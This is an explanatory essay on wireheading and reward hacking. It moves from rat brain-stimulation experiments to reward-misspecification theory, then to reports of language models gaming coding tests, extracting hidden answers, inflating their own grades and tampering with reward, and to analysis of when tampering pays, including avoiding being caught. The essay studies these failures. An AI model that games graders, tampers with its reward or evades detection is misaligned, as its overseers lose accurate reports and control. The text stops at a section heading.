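# Wireheading in reinforcement learning agents, and why evolution gave humans drives such as pain and hunger instead of a drive for survival

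## Reward, fitness and the origin of the word wirehead

AI researchers say that a learning machine is wireheading when it interferes with the source of its own reward. These machines use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a number (the reward) that scores its recent behaviour. A designer chooses the reward to track some goal. If the agent can reach the sensor or software that produces the number, it may learn to raise the number directly and stop making progress towards the goal. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a pedal to send electric current into their own brains.

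Animals also learn from internal signals, which nobody designed. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an animal's genes in later generations, but people do not feel their genes multiplying. They feel pain, hunger and thirst, which correlate only loosely with the spread of their genes. This raises the questions of how a reward and the goal behind it diverge, and why natural selection left humans with drives such as pain and hunger when a reward for survival itself looks much simpler.

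### The learning loop

The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) gives the example of a robot whose job is to keep a kitchen clean. The robot repeats a loop in which it receives an observation, such as a camera image of the worktop, picks an action, such as spraying, and receives a reward. It then updates its policy, the rule that takes it from observations to actions, so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The goal is to maximize total reward over the robot's lifetime, so a good policy will include many steps that earn no immediate reward, such as crossing the room to a dirty hob.

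The designer in the example rewards the robot for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, because that is easy to measure. The reward signal is the number the robot receives at each step, such as 3 when it has just used three millilitres. The reward function is the rule that computes this number, here a few lines of software that read a flow meter. The intended goal is a clean kitchen, which appears nowhere in the software. Fluid use is a proxy for that goal, a measurable quantity that usually goes with cleaning. The robot also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Standing at a dirty hob with a full bottle has a high value even though no reward has arrived yet.

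Many agents learn their value function by a rule called temporal-difference learning. Write V(s) for the current estimate in situation s, r for the reward that arrives on the way out of s, and s′ for the situation that comes next. After each step the agent changes its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is a small step size and γ, which is slightly below 1, discounts later reward. Suppose the robot at the hob has V(s) = 10, sprays, receives r = 3 and ends up in a situation that it values at 12. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket is 3 + 10.8 − 10 = 3.8, and the estimate rises to 10.38. Everything in the bracket except r comes from the agent's own estimates, so a fault in r distorts the values and, through them, the policy.

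In The Next Web's example, the owner comes home to find the robot pouring fluid down the sink. The reward function has run exactly as written and the reward signal is high, but the kitchen is dirty. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. The article treats "wireheading" as a synonym, but the word is more useful for a narrower case, in which the agent acts on the reward channel itself. For example, a robot is wireheading if it jams the flow meter so that the meter reads full flow with no bottle attached.

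Mathewson (2024) argues in *The Reward Problem* that rewards throughout the field come from people, who decide what good behaviour looks like and write code to score it. Even the simple reward for the board game Go (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 at every other step) depends on a human choice, because players' rule sets differ in rare cases and the programmers needed one that lets a computer score any finished game. Mathewson quotes the field's standard textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that how well an application works depends heavily on how well the reward signal frames its designer's goal.

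### Where an animal's reward comes from

The usual textbook diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, agent and environment, with the reward arriving from the environment. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) say in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that it is seriously misleading to read this diagram as an animal receiving food and injuries from the world around it.

Psychologists use "reward" for an object or event that an animal comes back for, such as a piece of cheese. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number, and its closest counterpart in an animal is the signal that certain neurons produce when the cheese arrives. The learner's environment also has to include more than the outside world. Singh and colleagues divide it into an external environment and an internal one, which consists of the animal's own bodily systems. They treat only the part of the animal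 that makes decisions as the learner. The muscles that carry out those decisions belong to its environment, and so does the machinery that computes reward. All of an animal's reward signals therefore come from inside the animal. The cheese affects them only through the nervous system, which also takes account of how full the stomach is, so the same piece produces less reward after a meal.

This gives each term from the kitchen example a biological counterpart. The reward function corresponds to inherited brain circuitry, and psychologists call what it responds to primary reward. The value function corresponds to secondary reward, such as the rustle of a food packet, which becomes attractive because food has followed it before. If the reward function is brain tissue, someone can reach it with a fine enough wire.

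### The rats

James Olds had just finished his doctorate when he put an electrode into a rat's brain in 1953. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he let the rat loose in an open field, gave it quarter-second bursts of current with a hand-held button, and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that an x-ray showed the electrode's tip in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, but that nobody definitively verified the location. Olds and Peter Milner then built an apparatus in which a rat could switch on the current itself, and published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to The Next Web, they reported a rate of 1,920 presses an hour, about one every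 two seconds.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described the method more fully four years later. Each press of the pedal sent a weak shock through the implanted wires for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get another. It never got any other reward for pressing. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, they pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour if the electrode was in a rewarding part of the brain, and two or three times in the whole experiment if it was in a punishing part.

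The effect depended heavily on the electrode's position. In one early survey, Olds tried 76 positions and found that rats sought stimulation at 36, avoided it at 11 and did neither at the rest. Rats stimulated themselves up to 7,000 times an hour in part of the midbrain, often around 5,000 times in the posterior hypothalamus, and about 200 times at the front of the forebrain.

To check whether the rats were merely stuck in a compulsive movement in a small box, Olds put the pedal at the far end of a maze. Hungry rats running for current learned almost as fast as hungry rats running for food, and by the end they ran as fast. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain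 to reach the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear to reach a meal. Olds thought the results suggested that the current excites cells that normally mediate the effects of food and sex. If he was right, the rats were exciting those cells without getting food or sex, much as the robot jams the flow meter.

Whether the rats became satiated also depended on the electrode site. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, the region named in the 1954 title, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. Later retellings about an insatiable rat therefore describe the hypothalamic result. *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) extended the work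 to primates.

### Did they starve?

No rat died in the original experiments, according to The Next Web, although in the popular version the rats pressed until they died of hunger. The rumour predates a 1971 study that seemed to support it. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how food-deprived rats press for food when current is also available. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* summarises a series of such studies, in which rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, chose the current over food even when this led to starvation. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review, reports that rats preferred the current to both food and water.

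Limited access to food matters a great deal here, because a rat that can eat only during a short daily session, and spends that session pressing the pedal for current, goes hungry until the next day. It will waste away even if it likes the current only slightly better than the food. With more time, the outcome may be quite different. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left the current available to one rat around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in all, until the experimenters ended the session. A rat probably couldn't keep that up for 20 days without eating and drinking, so this one presumably did both.

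*Feasibility and Safety* claims to refute the idea that this kind of stimulation trumps the need to eat. Its rats received current for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, levelled off within one to three weeks and then gained. But the current ran continuously whatever the animals did, so they never had to give up a meal to get it. The result is good evidence that the stimulation does not abolish appetite, but it doesn't show what a hungry rat does when it must choose, so the older experiments still stand on that point. Later work, described in *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning*, varied the strength of the current and had rats choose between it and things they like to taste. That work emphasized how similar the two kinds of reward are. The current therefore seems more like a very large reward that competes with others than an irresistible compulsion.

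### Wanting and liking

Olds and his contemporaries spoke of "pleasure centres". Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with bringing pleasure into the brain at a time when the psychology of learning focused on reinforcement. But the rats' pleasure was inferred from how often they pressed a pedal. According to The Next Web, neuroscientists have since proposed that the current may have caused "wanting" without "liking", so that the rats craved the next burst but didn't enjoy it. Pressing rates can't distinguish between the two, because a rat would press in either case. Human reports suggest that the stimulation was pleasurable. Patients whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath fitted with electrodes in the 1960s described extreme pleasure as well as a compulsion to repeat the stimulation, but his experiments were so ethically and scientifically dubious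 that they are weak evidence.

Singh and colleagues point out that the source and meaning of the reward are irrelevant to a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm uses the number r in its update, which changes the agent's later behaviour whether or not the agent can feel pleasure.

### From science fiction to AI

The word "wirehead" came through fiction. The Next Web credits it to Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), in which a detective finds a man who has apparently starved to death with current running into his brain. The word may not come from that story. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a message board thread, one reader reports finding only "current addiction" there, but "wirehead" in a Niven story of 1973. Another remembers it from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gives no page. Stories like Niven's helped to fix the image of the starving addict in the public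 mind.

Writers on AI then borrowed the term. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, an undated essay on machine intelligence, applies it to any agent that has short-circuited its reward system to get the pleasure without doing the useful work. He compares such agents to the rats, to drug addicts and to counterfeiters, who obtain money without the productive effort that money is supposed to encourage. In one of his examples, a machine given the job of cooling the planet measures its success with thermometers and dips them in liquid nitrogen. In another, a machine that has to find prime numbers raises its count of primes found without testing any numbers. Tyler thinks that systems built on reinforcement learning are especially likely to wirehead, and he sets out conditions under which a machine might resist. On the forum LessWrong, the word is used more broadly, for any method of maximising a good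 feeling while missing what people value.

### Fitness and survival

The robot's intended goal was a clean kitchen. The nearest thing to a goal in evolution is fitness, the expected contribution of an organism's genes to later generations. This is an analogy, since selection has no intentions and genes became common because they happened to leave more copies. Fitness is also different from staying alive. A mule may live for decades but almost never has a foal. If one bird lives ten years and raises two young, and another lives three years and raises six, selection will, other things equal, favour the genes of the short-lived bird. Survival adds to fitness only so far as it leads to offspring, or to help for relatives who carry the same genes, as when a sterile worker bee feeds her sisters. Because fitness is an expected contribution, it leaves out luck, so a healthy young animal killed by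 lightning had high fitness even though it left no offspring.

Biologists also separate the evolutionary reason for a behaviour (the "ultimate" cause) from the mechanism that produces it (the "proximate" cause). For example, the evolutionary reason animals explore is that those that explored with some caution found food more efficiently and knew where to run, so they left more descendants. This does not establish what makes a particular rat look round a corner today. The psychologist Clark Hull held that only bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and pain motivate behaviour directly, and that animals seek other things because they have come to associate them with relief from those needs. On his view, a rat would explore because exploring had led to food before.

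The evidence that Singh and colleagues review goes against him. Hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Children begin to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. A learned reward also weakens unless the original reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding without that. So animals seem to inherit a reward for exploring itself, which works even if they don't know what exploring is good for. Hunger is similar. People feel it because ancestors who felt it left more descendants, but they go to the fridge because they are hungry, without considering how many descendants they will leave.

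## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Researchers call a reward function misspecified when it scores something other than the intended goal, as with the robot that poured cleaning fluid down the sink. The problem arises without tampering with the meter, and it also affects rewards that look much more sensible than rewarding the use of fluid.

### A robot that earns more by cleaning less

A robot rewarded for collecting dirt can earn more by leaving the floor dirty. Suppose a vacuum robot earns 1 for every unit of dirt it picks up, in a room that holds 10 units. The units are far apart, so each takes about ten steps to reach and collect, and the robot has 100 steps. If it cleans the whole floor, it earns 10. But it can also empty its bag, so it can pick up the nearest unit, dump it and pick it up again. It then earns 1 every two steps, or about 50 in 100 steps, and leaves the floor about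 as dirty as it was.

If the robot removes k units for good, at ten steps each, and spends the rest of its 100 steps dumping and re-collecting, it earns k + (100 − 10k)/2 = 50 − 4k. Each unit it removes for good lowers its total reward by 4, because ten steps earn 1 by removal and 5 by dumping and re-collecting. Once a learning algorithm finds the dumping strategy, it will tend to push k down to zero.

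The designer could easily miss this. Among robots that never dump anything, reward equals dirt removed, so tests on a hundred of them would show a perfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. But the correlation depends on how those robots happened to behave. A proxy can also rise without any progress toward the goal, though this may hardly ever happen in ordinary behaviour. Optimization favours whatever raises the proxy most easily, so if an easy method bypasses the goal, optimization will probably lead to it. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary management in 1975.

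Subtracting 1 from the robot's reward for every unit it dumps would cancel what it gains from the loop. This fix works only because the designer has now thought of dumping. The robot could still knock over a plant pot and earn reward for collecting the soil.

In the best-known real case, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites this case alongside an older one from artificial evolution, in which a circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. It also cites experiments in which the true reward and the proxy rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. Good results early in training are therefore weak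 evidence that a proxy is safe.

### Can any proxy be safe?

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect to earn. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

In the vacuum example, let π be the policy of dumping and π′ the policy of cleaning without dumping. The proxy reward is 50 for π and 10 for π′, while the true reward, dirt removed for good, is 0 for π and 10 for π′. Two rewards are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, as these do, and unhackable otherwise.

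Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

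This rule of thumb fails when the robot can act at random. For example, the previously safe proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The first robot scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

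Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that includes all the small variations on at least one randomized policy. If a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable on such a set, and neither scores all policies equally, then they rank every policy in the set in the same order.

The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. Suppose one policy is best on both rewards, the other is worst on both, and the agent chooses the best one with probability λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture matches any given policy's proxy score at some value α and its true score at some value β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the given policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. An unhackable pair therefore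 needs α = β for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not help, since that set has volume too.

The outlook is better with a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues claim in their Theorem 2 that a useful unhackable proxy, different from the true reward, always exists if the list contains at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one line. Two policies aren't enough because, if the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only give the same ranking, reverse it or rank them equally.

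Taken literally, the theorems imply that a designer should limit the available policies or the optimization rather than look for a simple proxy that survives any amount of optimization. But the standard is very strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if no learner would ever find the better one. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. In earlier experiments that they cite, optimizing an imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

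### Proxies that work near familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how people choose proxies. A designer usually has some typical behaviour in mind, called the base policy, and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. A proxy is r-correlated if its reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

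In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the goal is to keep total commute time short. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely and average speed rose, while the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the base policy gave no information about what the proxy would reward there.

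The same thing happened in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). The last column shows the results when training included a penalty for straying from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Optimized for the proxy | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
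| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In the chatbot row, the "true" reward was itself a learned model of human preferences, though a larger and more robust one. The researchers did not train a chatbot directly on it because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

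The penalty comes from a theorem. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's distribution of situations and actions departs from that of the base policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Then

[J_true(π) − J_true(base)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(base)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²) }.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, and the true reward must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2, and the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have got worse. The theorem applies only when the new policy does things the base policy at least sometimes does. It therefore gives no guarantee for the vacuum robot, even though the proxy and the true reward are perfectly correlated among robots that never dump.

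This advice on choosing a proxy is much easier to follow than Skalse and colleagues'. A designer picks a measure that tracks the goal closely in familiar behaviour, then keeps the agent near that behaviour. The stronger the correlation, the further the agent can be allowed to stray. But the restriction also keeps the agent away from unfamiliar behaviour that would have been good. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65, so the penalized policy captured only a small part of the possible improvement.

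The definition also excludes an agent that games its proxy but still does slightly better than a poor base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and notes that it considers only proxies that were reasonable targets to begin with. That restriction seems right for practical purposes, since we would expect optimizing an absurd measure to go badly.

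### Coding models and their tests

Most current evidence comes from large language models that write software. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on real projects. The model gets a copy of the code and a description of a fault, and earns reward if its repair passes a hidden set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code, but a model can also pass by finding a leaked copy of the official repair or by writing code that works only for the tested cases.

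METR, which evaluates AI models, was already reporting in June 2025 that frontier models gamed the scoring of its tasks, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's (2026) overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its report on February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark.

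By June 2026 this behaviour was interfering with tests of what models can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. When METR (2026) ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

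METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so 270 hours is hard to believe as a measure of ability. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

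Better defences can stop cheating from earning reward. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 1,300 runs of very long software tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing an exploit in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. None of the identified exploits earned any reward. The audit can only find cheating that leaves traces, so the true rates may be higher.

Models also search for leaked answers when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Gui blocked the network and removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories, so the models could not get the official fixes. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest tasks and often after an honest attempt had stalled. On two of the easier tasks, no model searched. Gui thinks the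 models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers, but did not observe the training.

Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and found almost none of this behaviour. But Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem looks too strong. Rogero reports an audit by the software company Cursor, in which another model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark and classified 63% of the successful repairs as coming from retrieving a known solution. Answers were easy to reach in Cursor's runs but not in Gui's, and a model may well use an easily available answer even if it wouldn't search hard for one.

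By contrast, MiniMax M2.7 was the only model in *SWE-Marathon* that never submitted an exploit, but in Gui's tests it looked for answers on nine of the ten tasks from two of the projects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling such figures into one rate, because studies differ in what they count and in how much opportunity they give the model to cheat. These differences may also be why it is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two studies that mostly found they do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found they cheat less.

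There is better evidence that reinforcement learning contributes. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9% on the same benchmark. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other models or benchmarks.

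### Behaviour and motive

If a model extracts the expected answer during a run, that is good evidence that it will do such things under those conditions, but it doesn't establish why. Past reward may have strengthened a habit of trying certain steps when the model gets stuck. The model may have misjudged what the task allows. Or it may represent the grader, the automated process that scores its work, and choose actions that the grader will score highly. Similarly, the rate at which Olds's rats pressed the lever could not show whether they wanted the stimulation or liked it.

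A narrow habit of reward hacking might stay in coding tasks, while a general tendency to satisfy graders could appear wherever a model detects one. Anthropic's November 2025 study found that models that learned to reward hack in training also became more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research, which suggests that the effects can spread. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's investigators concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

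Watching a model do what its developers want can't distinguish a model that tracks the grader from one that tracks the developers' intent either, because the two act identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding task, in which the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise.

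If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might have recognized a test and played along. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model that wanted to please users might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. The team checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

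They then tested two snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. The earlier snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

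This is much stronger evidence about motive than a count of exploits, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the belief. But the o3 snapshots had received no safety training, so the result may not hold for the model that OpenAI released, and the experiments cover mainly coding. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The two would behave alike under supervision, but the second would have no reason to keep satisfying graders that could no longer affect it.

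## Agents that can change their own reward signal

The vacuum robot that dumps dirt and picks it up again is rewarded by a function that works exactly as its designer wrote it. A wireheading robot would change the function, or the readings that go into it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, point out that wireheading needs a different fix from other reward hacking. A designer can replace a badly chosen reward with a better one, but this makes no difference if the agent can set the signal to any value it likes.

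### Where an agent can interfere

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward as the output of a process with several parts. Sensors supply data to a reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer. People often have some way to correct the function or train it further.

An agent can tamper with the program that computes its reward, or with that program's output. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Olds's rats are another example, since the current acted directly on their reward circuitry. An agent can also tamper with the feedback that shapes the reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer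 and learns to send itself one that gives everything the maximum reward. They count this as tampering with the reward function because it changes the function. An agent can also leave the function alone and feed it false data. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

Tyler's planet-cooling machine, which dips its thermometers in liquid nitrogen, tampers with the input. The thermometers still work and lower readings still count as better, but the readings no longer depend on the planet's temperature. His prime-number machine, which raises its count without testing any numbers, is harder to classify. It has falsified an input if the reward function is only the rule applied to the count, but it has tampered with the function if the counter is part of it. Everitt and colleagues accept that the answer depends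 on which part of the world the designer regards as the reward function. The line between tampering and normal behaviour also depends on the designer's assumptions. A robot can change its camera image by turning its head, which is normal behaviour, or by holding a picture in front of the camera, which is tampering.

The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, but mistakenly gives the agent an initial reward function that adds 1 for each rock and subtracts 1 for each diamond. A user stands on one square and will correct the function if the agent walks past. Two other squares flip the sign of the reward, one for rocks and one for diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by avoiding the user, making both rewards positive, and then delivering both rocks and diamonds.

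### Why the agent cannot simply discount false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that even a clever agent cannot tell from its rewards alone which of them are corrupted. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The shower reward may be false, but the robot would have the same experience if its owner really wanted it in the shower and the reward for baking cakes were the false one.

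An agent's failure can be measured by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the truth from the start. If any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs any world in which true rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a mirror world in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x. The corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same numbers in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps.

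For example, suppose the best policy in the first world earns 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns 10. The best policy in the mirror world also earns 90. An agent that earns 70 in the first world earns 30 in the mirror world, so its regret is 20 in the first and 60 in the mirror. Its safest option is to earn 50 in both, with a regret of 40 in each. The worst possible regret is 80.

As its authors say, the theorem is not very surprising, because it allows any kind of corruption. In practice, the designer has to supply some information that the corruption can't affect. For instance, the designer might specify that the agent's rewards are always accurate in the laboratory.

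### When tampering pays

Africa and Ting work out when tampering beats honest work for an agent that maximizes the reward it observes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount on later reward, as in temporal-difference learning. They assume that some tampering action always yields a reward of 1, that honest work yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and that the tampering action is available in every situation. An agent that tampers at every step then earns

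1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the most that any policy could earn. Now suppose the agent works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best. It earns at most r at once. From the next step on it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ), which is worth γ/(1 − γ) today. Tampering straight away is therefore better by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

If r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, always tampering is worth 10 and always working is worth at most 8. Working for one step before tampering is worth at most 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, which is 0.2 less than tampering from the start.

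Even an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0, which maximizes only its next reward, will still tamper with its reward signal if doing so raises that reward immediately. A low γ helps prevent tampering only when the agent has to take several unrewarding steps first.

The assumption that tampering always remains available is much less likely to hold. Suppose the designer has a 3% chance at each step of catching a tampering agent and switching it off for good. Permanent tampering is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.97), or about 7.9, so an agent that can earn 8 by working should work. Fairly light supervision can therefore be enough to deter tampering when work earns a high reward, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid getting caught.

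*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes a small demonstration of the basic result, in which an agent explores a maze in search of a reward dispenser, planning six steps ahead. One square lets the agent replace every future reward with the largest number the software can handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent explores normally until this square is within six steps, then goes straight to it. Afterwards every action earns the maximum, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Because the agent chooses its actions by predicting reward, this outcome follows almost directly from its design. The derivation shows which policy earns the most observed reward, but not whether ordinary training leads an agent to that policy.

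### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two language models that are small by current standards (seven to eight billion parameters). The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds. In each round, the model answered and received a reward, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the model.

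In the control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model answered and then graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and this grade was its reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but its reward was still the outside score. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward.

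When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under outside grading. In the selfgrade condition, the gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 on summarization, but was about 0.20 when models classified film reviews. Africa and Ting suspect that honest work has a lower expected reward on ambiguous tasks, which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive.

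The 0.92 gap overstates the effect of controlling the reward. Models in the honest condition also graded their summaries about 0.55 too high, although this did not increase their reward, so controlling the reward explains less than half of the gap. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the scoring method, because the outside score was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and even good summaries rarely score near 1.

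Accuracy unsurprisingly stayed low when nothing rewarded it. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper and keep doing the task. The main limitation is that the models did not have to discover a way to tamper, because they were given a place to write their own reward and a high number was always easy to write. The experiment shows that small models trained with reinforcement learning will exploit such an opening, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a larger model would find or create one.

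### The delusion box

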